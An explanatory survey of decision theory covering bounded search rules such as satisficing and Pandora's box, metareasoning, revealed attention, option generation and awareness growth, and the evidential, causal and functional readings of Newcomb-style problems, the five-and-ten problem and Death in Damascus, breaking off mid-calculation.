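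The definition also separates two reasons why becoming a doctor may not be an option for someone from a disadvantaged background. She may lack the information to imagine the career at all, or she may imagine it but not think it feasible for someone like her, in which case a brochure about medical schools probably wouldn't help her much. This is a plausible account of how people deliberate, but it would be too lenient as a standard for judging them, since someone who never bothered to think of a second option would automatically choose the best of her options.

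### Satisficing as a search rule

Simon wanted a standard of rationality that creatures with limited information and computing power could meet. The usual formula requires an agent to foresee the outcomes, rank them all and assign them probabilities, and he knew of no evidence that people do this in complex choices. His rule, which economists now call satisficing, only requires the agent to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the aspiration level as the boundary. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

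Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon does not deny that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. If both offers arrive on the same day, he takes the higher. But offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or reject each before he sees the next, so he never gets to choose between the two. A satisficer can therefore prefer a better option to one that is good enough, and differs from other choosers only in when he stops looking. Settling for a good enough option because no best one exists is a different case, since more searching would not find one.

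Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions.

The aspiration level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. An agent who finds nothing satisfactory can also look for more options instead of lowering her standards, and Simon expected persistent agents to do this more. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probabilities. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the options provided and tried to invent safer ones.

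If the seller knows the probabilities of future offers, he can calculate the best acceptance price. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. On the third day he must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. His expected price if he waits for the second day is therefore (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000)/3 = $16,000, so on the first day he should accept only $18,000. Simon proves that, in general, the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected price from refusing and continuing in the best way. A seller who doesn't know the probabilities can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as he sees the offers, which Simon thought was the kind of rationality people actually achieve.

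### Which box to open next

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a problem in which the searcher knows the probabilities and also chooses the order of the search. The searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each prize it might contain, and the prizes in different boxes are independent. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps the best prize she has found.

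Each box has a reservation value *z*. If Pandora already had a prize worth *z*, she would be indifferent between keeping it and opening that one box before stopping. Suppose a box costs 1 to open and contains 10 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. With *z* in hand, she has a one-half chance of improving her prize by 10 − *z*, so:

0.5 × (10 − *z*) = 1, which gives *z* = 8

With 7 in hand, opening the box brings an expected improvement of 1.5 at a cost of 1. With 9 in hand, the expected improvement is only 0.5, which is less than the cost. If all the boxes are like this one, she should keep searching until she has something worth at least 8. This threshold works like an aspiration level, but it is derived from the costs and probabilities instead of from experience.

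When the boxes differ, Weitzman's rule is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Call the box just described A, and suppose box B also costs 1 to open but contains 25 with probability 0.2. Each box on its own has an expected net value of 4, but B has the higher reservation value, 20, so Pandora should open it first. If she starts with A, she will go on to open B whatever she finds, because even with 10 in hand, B offers an expected improvement of 0.2 × 15 = 3, which exceeds its cost. If she starts with B, she has a 0.2 chance of finding the 25 and not having to pay to open A. Starting with B therefore has an expected net value of 7.2, compared with 7 for starting with A. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains such cases similarly.

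Weitzman ranks policies for searching, and the best policy need not begin with the option that would be best if it were the only one. In his example, a research department has two technologies it could develop. One is cheaper and quicker to develop, has a higher expected reward and varies less. The department should still start with the other, because doing so gives a slightly higher expected value, 56.3 rather than 55.9.

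The rule can fail if the problem changes slightly. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without opening it, and finds that both the order and the stopping point can change. If only box A is left and Pandora has nothing, taking it unopened is worth 5 and opening it first is worth 4. Opening it first helps only if she has something else she could take instead. With a prize worth *y* in hand, opening A is worth 4 + 0.5*y*, so it is the best choice only if *y* is between 2 and 8.

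Weitzman lists other simplifications, including the assumption that no new opportunities appear during the search. Pandora knows which boxes there are, but not what they contain. *The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) points out that models of sequential search describe the trade-off between looking further and settling for the best option found so far, but do not explain how new options arise.

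### Deciding how long to decide

Pandora works out her reservation values without effort, but people have to think to work out whether more thought is worthwhile. Savage raised this difficulty in 1967 with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the bettor to act on all the logical implications of what she knows, so she would have to calculate the digit even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without leading to a paradox.

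Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide how to*, describes an agent who can take either $100 or an amount that depends on a particular 500-digit number, which is $200 if the number isn't prime and nothing if it is. Suppose he gives each possibility a credence of one half, so that both options are worth $100 to him. He could also test the number before choosing, which would get him $200 half the time and $100 otherwise. That averages $150, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than $50. But he may not know how long the test will take or whether his calculator can do it. A book of algorithms might help, but then he has to decide whether to buy the book. Each way of reducing his uncertainty about the options is another option, which brings its own uncertainty.

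Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way the agent could reduce his uncertainty about its members. He starts with ordinary acts, adds procedures for choosing among them, then procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on. One level for every whole number is generally not enough, because a procedure might use one computation from the first level, another from the second, and so on up the levels, and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues through the transfinite ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to count past infinity. If there is a limit on how much any one computation can reveal, the construction eventually stops adding options. The set then includes all the agent's ways of improving his choice, and Lipman argues that the agent must choose whichever option looks best to him, because nothing else could explain his choosing a different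 one.

The economist who models the agent goes through these levels, not the agent himself. The proof shows that a suitable set exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the agent's view of his options as given. Lipman uses it to answer the charge that economists contradict themselves when they assume that people with limited rationality choose the best decision procedure, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to test the number for primality.

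Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald offered a more practical answer by treating a computation as an act whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus what is lost through delay. According to the summary of a chapter of their book in Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), computing is pointless if the delay would lose more than the computation would gain, or if the result couldn't change the choice. To estimate the value with little computation, a program can assume that it will act immediately after the next computation.

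That shortcut can stop deliberation too early. Suppose a flat is worth 13 to a buyer. A house is worth 8 to her if its roof is sound, plus another 8 if its foundations are, and each is independently sound with probability one half. The house has an expected value of 8, so she prefers the flat. A good report on either the roof or the foundations alone would raise that value only to 12, so neither survey is worth anything if she must choose straight after it. But there is a one-quarter chance that both are sound, which would make the house worth 3 more than the flat, so knowing about both is worth 0.75. If each survey costs 0.2, she should check the roof first and the foundations only if the roof is sound, because this costs only 0.3 on average.

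Selecting computations optimally is itself intractable, so in *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) have a program learn an approximate policy. They use the fact that the true value of information lies between two estimates that are easier to compute, which in this example are 0 and 0.75. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) ask how to divide limited resources, such as time, between planning a computation and carrying it out.

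These methods end the regress by applying a rule without deliberating about it at the time. The rule may be poor, but a designer can improve it beforehand, or the agent can learn a better one from experience. Simon's seller similarly adjusts his price after each disappointing day without first estimating what another day's information is worth.

### What choices reveal when attention is unknown

If someone chooses pasta when fish is also on the menu, an observer will usually infer that she doesn't prefer fish, but this may be wrong if she didn't notice the fish. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of a person who picks the best result on the first page of a web search when there is one she would like more on the second. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) makes the point more generally: standard data on choices don't separate what people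 want from what they perceive.

Marketing researchers call the options a person pays attention to her consideration set. If this set could be anything, every pattern of choices would fit every preference, because she might have overlooked everything except what she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one restriction. Let *S* be the set of available options and Γ(*S*) the set she considers. Then:

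Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*) whenever *x* is not in Γ(*S*)

In words, removing an option she doesn't consider leaves her consideration set unchanged. This is true of someone who is unaware of *x* and unaware that she is missing anything, and of someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers.

Their main example, with dishes in place of letters, is a diner whose choices go round in a circle. Two quite different preferences explain them:

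| Menu | Choice | Considered, if she ranks curry, fish, pasta | Considered, if she ranks fish, pasta, curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, pasta, curry | fish | fish, pasta | all three |
| Fish, pasta | fish | both | both |
| Pasta, curry | pasta | pasta | both |
| Fish, curry | curry | both | curry |

Her choices reveal that she prefers fish to pasta, but not whether she prefers fish or curry. She chooses fish from the full menu, but curry when pasta is removed. If she had not been considering pasta, removing it would have changed neither her consideration set nor her choice. So she considered pasta and chose fish over it.

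A second example concerns advice about what is good for people. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that *y* is better for someone than *x* if she sometimes chooses *y* when *x* is available but never chooses *x* when *y* is. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle. The shop never puts *x* there when it has *y*, because both come in large boxes and *y* has priority. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore favours *y*, although she prefers *x*. Her other choices reveal this preference. With four products in stock she buys *z*, when *y* sells out she buys *x*, and when *z* sells out too she buys *t*. The first change shows that she prefers *z* to *y*, and the second that she prefers *x* to *z*.

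The method works only if the shopper's choices are somewhat inconsistent. If they are perfectly consistent, they don't show whether she compared every product or noticed only the one she bought. The restriction can also fail, because removing an unnoticed product from a crowded shelf may help a shopper notice another.

### How options come to mind

Most experiments on decision-making give people a list of options, so they can't show how people come up with options themselves. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) showed handball players videos of matches, paused at moments of decision. The players imagined having the ball, named the first move that occurred to them, listed any others they could think of, and then picked the one they thought best. Their earlier ideas were better on average than their later ones, so a longer list did not guarantee these players a better choice.

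Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips, Karen Huang and Fiery Cushman studied how people come up with options before choosing between them, in nine experiments with 3,972 US residents reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*. They found that people draw up a short list using stored estimates of how valuable options have been in the past, which take little effort to use. People then assess the options on that list by what matters in the present situation. For example, a cook whose guest is allergic to nuts might first think of her most successful recipes and only then reject those containing nuts.

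An earlier paper, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016), reports eight experiments, as well as simulations in which this two-step method balanced the effort of planning against the accuracy of the result. The method tends to miss options that have rarely been useful but suit the present case. It may also search in the wrong order. Pandora should open box B before box A, but the two have the same average value, so stored averages wouldn't bring B to mind first.

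People draw on more than memory when they generate options. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave people three poorly structured decision problems and tested their memory, their cognitive control and how readily they produced ideas. Ease in producing ideas helped to explain how well people generated options, even after allowing for memory. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* suggests that options may come from memory almost automatically in familiar situations, while unfamiliar or complex situations probably demand more deliberate effort.

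### Discovering a new act or outcome

Someone who is unaware of a possibility has no credence in it, not even the credence of zero they would have if they had considered it and ruled it out. The usual rule for learning, which sets new credences equal to old ones conditional on the evidence, doesn't cover discovering such a possibility, because there is no old credence to start from.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent discovers a new possibility, her credences in the old ones should keep the same ratios to each other. For any old possibilities *A* and *B*, with *P* for her credences before the discovery and *P*′ for those after it:

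*P*′(*A*) / *P*′(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)

Suppose a doctor thinks a rash must be either an allergy (0.6) or an infection (0.4), and then hears of a parasite that could also cause it. If she gives the parasite a credence of 0.1, the others fall to 0.54 and 0.36, still in the ratio of three to two. If she later rules out the parasite, ordinary learning takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule has "reverse" in its name. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the parasite should get.

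Discovering a new act may instead require finer distinctions among the old states. If the walker with the umbrella remembers the raincoat in the hall, she may have to ask whether it leaks, which didn't matter before. Her state "it rains" then splits into rain with a leaking coat and rain with a sound one, and the credences of the two must add up to the old 0.6. If she assigns a credence of 0.06 to rain with a leaking coat and a utility of 0 to getting soaked, the raincoat scores 0.54 × 6 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.04. This is less than its previous score of 6.4 but still more than the umbrella's 5.

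Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one example, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now seem to have less reason to suspect an affair relative to mere friendship, because the party would explain both the visit and the secrecy without an affair. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of the two probabilities the same.

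A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then reconsider what the visit is evidence for. The rule then holds for the first step, but you should act on the credences you have after the second, and the rule doesn't determine those.

People also know that they overlook things. The walker can't give a utility to an option she hasn't thought of, but she may know from experience that a minute's reflection turns up a better option one time in ten, and that such an option is better by 2 on average. Reflection then has an expected gain of 0.2, minus the utility she loses by spending the minute, and she can compare it with leaving at once. She needs a record of similar occasions to make that estimate, and she won't have one for the most unfamiliar decisions.

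## What would happen if an option were taken

Whatever options are on her list, an agent scores each one by supposing that she takes it. The subscript in *P*ₐ(*o*) marks this supposition. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella scored 4 under one way of supposing and 7 under another. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of supposition is right, and the disagreement matters most when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

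### Three readings of the subscript

Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, as Jeffrey's formula does:

*P*ₐ(*o*) = *P*(*o* | *a*)

The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had taken *a*.

Causal decision theory counts only what depends on the act itself. In its simplest version, which Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in the 1970s, the probability is the agent's credence in a conditional:

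*P*ₐ(*o*) = *P*(if she took *a*, *o* would result)

Philosophers usually evaluate such a conditional by looking at the possible situations in which she takes *a* that are most like the actual one. These situations have the same past as the actual one until about the moment of choice, so supposing a different act doesn't change earlier events.

Functional decision theory supposes something different again. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat an agent as carrying out a decision function, a fixed mathematical rule that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She supposes that this function returns *a*:

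*P*ₐ(*o*) = *P*(if her decision function returned *a*, *o* would result)

They compare her to one of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but nobody would imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. If both calculators happen to be pink, though, it is easy to imagine one being green while the other stayed pink.

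The causal version needs a correction for cases where there is no fact about what an option would lead to. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" may both be false. Both then get a credence of zero, so the bet scores 0, the same as declining it, even though it always loses money. David Lewis avoided the problem by asking what the chances would be if you took the bet, which gives a score of −99.50. Gallow shows that the main versions of causal decision theory agree whenever each act has a determinate result.

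Causing a good outcome does not always count in an option's favour. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, imagines that the world will improve tomorrow if either you or Mary presses a button today, and that Mary will certainly press hers later. If you press first, you cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway. Unless you care who causes it, pressing is no better than not pressing. Conditionals about what would happen if each option were taken give the two options equal scores, whereas counting the good effects of each act would favour pressing. Hedden concluded in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and improves on it. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory relied on such conditionals all along, or at least accepted a version of the theory that did.

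### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known test of these theories in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this and values each dollar at one unit of utility.

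| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

On the evidential reading, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

*EU*(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

*EU*(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

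On the causal reading, the contents are the same whatever she does now. If her credence that the box is full is *q*, then:

*EU*(one box) = 1,000,000*q*

*EU*(both boxes) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Taking both boxes scores 1,000 more than taking one, whatever *q* is. The functional scores are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, this time because the predictor used an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning had led to a different act, the prediction would probably have been different too.

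The evidential and functional readings rank the options differently in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Her probability of avoiding cancer is then 0.206 given that she smokes and 0.794 given that she abstains, so the evidential scores are 207,000 for smoking and 794,000 for abstaining. On the causal reading, smoking scores 1,000 more than abstaining. The functional reading gives the same difference, because the lesion does not contain a model of her decision.

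The philosopher Ellery Eells developed evidential decision theorists' answer to this example. If the lesion leads to smoking by producing a craving, then once an agent feels the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. She can therefore smoke, but similar reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In a case from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. On both the evidential and the causal reading, she would not pay once she was in town, because paying would then be a loss, and the driver can probably tell this in advance. If being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, an agent who would pay loses the equivalent of $10,990 on average, and one who would not loses $990,000. On the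 functional reading, she should pay even after the rescue, because she is choosing the output that the driver tried to predict.

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Desert, after the rescue | don't pay | don't pay | pay |

### One box or two

The main argument for taking both boxes is that doing so dominates taking one. The opaque box is either full or empty, and in each case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Kment gives a related argument from Nozick's paper. If the agent could look inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She already knows that she would choose this way if she were better informed, so she should do the same now.

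A defender of taking one box can reply that dominance arguments work only if the states do not depend on the choice. If the smoker deciding whether to quit used living to eighty as a state, she would find smoking more pleasant whether or not she lived that long, and would wrongly see no reason to quit. Both sides reject this argument. Causal decision theorists reject it because quitting would lengthen her life, and they point out that taking one box does not change what is in the other. Their opponents think a dominance argument also fails when the choice is evidence about the state, or when the state depends on a prediction based on a model of the agent.

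The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. The philosopher James Joyce, defending causal decision theory, replies that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the one-boxer was lucky to face a full box and still left $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad method. For example, a predictor might pay only people who choose whichever option comes first alphabetically, and nobody would adopt that rule in general. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however she reaches her decision. They also note that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would have no reason to bind herself to abstain from smoking.

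That last point shows that the two cases differ, but a causal decision theorist can explain why. Binding herself before the prediction would help cause the box to be full, while taking one box today would not.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that agents who follow the theory do better. If both boxes are transparent, an agent gets more by taking both, whether she sees the million in the second box or sees that it is empty. Agents who follow functional decision theory may face full boxes more often, but that is a different measure of success from how much they get out of the boxes in front of them. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with a high lifetime score would have reason to use the theory, although this would depend on whom the agent met, since someone might punish agents for following it.

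Schwarz also describes a person wondering whether to have a child. He knows that parenthood would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, he might not exist. Under functional decision theory, this counts in favour of having a child, even though he already exists. Following the advice makes his life worse and gives him only evidence about his father's reasoning. Schwarz would rather change an agent's utilities than its decision theory. An agent that cares about its twin will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a proud agent may refuse blackmail, and neither has to suppose that the past was different.

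### Supposing something that will not happen

Under each theory, the agent evaluates several acts, although only one will occur. Suppose a could/would/should algorithm, which triggers whichever alternative has the highest number, runs on a deterministic machine and is going to turn left. When it calculates what would happen if it turned right, it is evaluating an act that its design and surroundings rule out.

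At any point in a deterministic program's run, only one future is physically possible. This rules out the obvious explanation of why programs that compare options are useful, which is that they pick the best of several things they really could do. People and chess programs still often do well by comparing alternatives, so some ways of filling in the "would" numbers must be better than others. A designer has to find a way to combine "the program turns right" with everything else the program believes, without letting it conclude that the laws of physics have failed.

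Evidential decision theory runs into trouble immediately, because conditional probability is a ratio:

*P*(*o* | *a*) = *P*(*o* and *a*) / *P*(*a*)

If the agent is certain that she won't take *a*, the denominator is zero and the option has no score. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent leaves every act but one without a score. Leaving out acts with zero probability makes the choice depend on the agent's expectations about herself. An agent certain that she will take both boxes can't score taking one, so she takes both, however good the predictor is. Likewise, an agent certain that she will take one box takes one.

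A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined, but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would have many other bad consequences. If the left path is worth 6, the right path is worth 10, and damaged circuits subtract 50, then going right scores about −40, because an agent that goes right is almost certainly damaged. The score counts the damage against going right, even though going right would not cause it. The agent therefore goes left and never learns that the right path is better.

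One remedy is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take each action with some small probability. If the agent plays similar games often enough, it can learn what usually happens when it goes right while working properly. However, it gives up some value each time it tries an inferior action, and the method doesn't help with a decision the agent faces only once.

### Cutting the action loose

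An agent using causal decision theory does not infer that its circuits are damaged when it supposes that it takes the right path. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method represents the world as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To suppose an act, the agent deletes the arrows leading into the act's node, sets the node to the chosen value, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

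A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows the difference this makes. An artificial agent has invested in a company and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse, she sends it a message that asks for $100 million and explains these conditions.

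Once the agent has received the message, it can infer that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses. The evidential scores are therefore −100 million for paying and −150 million for refusing. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the message to the payment, but none runs from the payment to the scandal. When the agent deletes the arrow into the payment and sets the payment to "yes", the probability of a scandal stays the same and the agent is $100 million poorer, so refusing is better. Refusing also loses less on average. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million, counting the rare scandals in which it gets no message, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

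The method assumes that the action is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model would contain transistors or neurons instead, and that it may be hard to say which of them make up the action when an agent runs on several machines. Treating the action as one node can also omit relevant facts. For example, if some choices take so much computation that the machine might overheat, a graph that leaves out the machine's internal parts may not show that risk.

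Where the designer makes the cut also affects the ranking. In Newcomb's problem, cutting at the physical action favours taking both boxes. Cutting at the circuitry that produces the action favours taking one box if the predictor scanned that circuitry, because the prediction then changes along with the choice. Functional decision theorists cut at the mathematical output of the decision procedure, which also favours one box. The last two cuts differ when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a distant program that uses the same procedure but has never examined the agent's circuits, because only cutting at the output changes the program's move along with the agent's.

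### Bets on the past

Treating an action as independent of its causes creates problems when the agent cares about those causes. The philosopher Arif Ahmed imagines someone who is certain of determinism and has to decide whether to raise her arm. Each choice is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she does not raise it.

| | The past and the laws guarantee that she doesn't raise it | They don't |
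|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

She can't affect yesterday or the laws, so on the causal reading her credence *c* in the proposition stays the same whichever act she supposes. Raising her arm then scores 11*c* − 1 and keeping it down scores 11*c* − 10, so raising it is better by 9. But she knows that if she raises it, the past and the laws did not guarantee that she would keep it down, and she will lose $1. If she keeps it down, she will win $1. She could win the $10 prize only by raising her arm in a world where the past and the laws prevent her from raising it.

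Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. The causal calculation goes wrong because of how most causal decision theorists interpret the conditional. On Lewis's account, the closest situation in which she acts differently has almost exactly the same past, followed by a "small miracle", a slight violation of the actual laws. Another of Ahmed's cases uses this account to create a paradox about laws. You are confident that *L* is a deterministic law, and you gain 1 by asserting something true. If *L* is true and you assert it, denying it would have required a small miracle that made *L* false, so your denial would have been true too. On the causal reading, denying *L* never scores less than asserting it, however confident you are in *L*.

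Under Kment's remedy, you hold fixed the facts that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. As a result, you should evaluate your options evidentially if you assume that those facts determine your act, and causally if you assume that they don't. Your overall score for each option is a weighted average of the two results, with weights that depend on your beliefs about whether your act is predetermined.

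In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better by 979,000 on the evidential reading and worse by 1,000 on the causal reading. If the weights are the agent's credences that her act is and isn't predetermined, and the prediction is 99% reliable in both cases, taking one box is better overall once her credence in predetermination exceeds about 0.001. Kment accepts that this account sometimes disagrees with orthodox causal decision theory about Newcomb cases, and rejects the unrestricted dominance principle for that reason. Anyone who finds the argument for taking both boxes compelling will see this as a serious objection. But the bet on the arm suggests that it does not always make sense to hold the past fixed while supposing an act that the past rules out.

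### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong even without a predictor or a bet on the past. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays whatever amount the agent takes. It searches for proofs about the payoff from each act. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

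Let *A* be the amount it takes and *U* the amount it receives. The trouble comes from a sentence that *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* writes out:

(*A* = 5 → *U* = 5) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = 0)

The second half looks absurd, but the agent can prove the whole sentence if it searches for long enough:

1. If the agent finds a proof of the sentence, it takes the $5, because it is programmed to do so.
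2. It then receives $5, so the first half is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in standard logic "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false.
4. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true.
5. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true can prove the sentence itself.
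6. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Searching longer does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent programmed to search for a proof of one arbitrary sentence, and to act only if it finds one, is not really trying to maximise anything. *Embedded Agency* concedes that the $10 default makes the example lopsided, and considers an agent that takes whichever act looks better in the first proofs it finds. In this simple universe the shortest proofs are the sensible ones, so the agent takes the $10. In a universe that behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the sensible proofs are longer while the spurious ones may not be, so the agent might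 find a spurious proof first.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* traces the problem to a rule hidden in the program that makes the agent take the $5 if it can prove that it will, even though expecting to do something is not a reason to do it. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly argues that an agent should not infer how good a choice is from the fact that it makes that choice. Both diagnoses seem right, but neither gives a rule for calculating what taking the $10 would have paid.

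Löb's theorem also causes problems for several standard logics of belief and knowledge, which underlie many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent if an agent can form certain sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two new logics that avoid the inconsistency. The new logics may allow an agent to reason safely about itself, but consistent beliefs alone do not determine what would happen if the agent took an action that it won't take.

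### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Functional decision theory has the same difficulty in its central step. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem, that is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. To score taking both boxes, the agent must suppose that the same function returns something else, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They instead assume that the agent starts with a graph of how everything else depends on the function's output, and they describe constructing that graph as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

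Some decision theorists regard working out what would happen if a function returned a different output as a technical problem. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true. They add that the agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the function returned something else.

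Schwarz doubts that these comparisons help. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent reasoned that way about her decision function, supposing that it returned "both boxes" would let her conclude that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars, or a round square. A second difficulty is that if she remains certain of basic arithmetic, she must also remain certain of facts that rule out the supposition. Her credences would then no longer obey the laws of probability, and the expected utility formula assumes that they do.

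Schwarz's third worry is that the supposition concerns a general rule instead of an event at a particular time and place. If the function had returned a different act in this problem, it is unclear whether its outputs in other problems would have stayed the same. If its outputs there would change too, an agent might have to choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. Schwarz wonders why the agent can't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider supposing a different decision function, but they argue that the agent would still have to imagine predictors of her actual function responding as if it had changed, so the problem would remain.

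In Newcomb's problem, it is fairly clear what the agent should suppose would happen if she took a given option, because the story includes an accurate model of her. In most decisions, other people resemble her only partly. Without a rule for what else to change when she supposes she chooses differently, she can't work out which of them would also choose differently.

### When leaning towards an option changes its score

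Each reading so far has given one ranking of the options, but on the causal reading the ranking can change as the agent makes up her mind. Gibbard and Harper's example, Death in Damascus, comes from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death will look in the city written in his appointment book, which is based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be.

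Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let *p* be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. Staying scores 100*p* and riding scores 100(1 − *p*). If he leans towards riding, *p* rises, and once it reaches 0.9, staying scores 90 and riding 10. But if he decides to stay, *p* falls and riding looks better.

Andy Egan's psychopath button, published in 2007, is a one-sided version. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that getting rid of psychopaths is worth 5, dying is worth −100, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. Leaving the button alone scores 0. On the causal reading, pressing scores:

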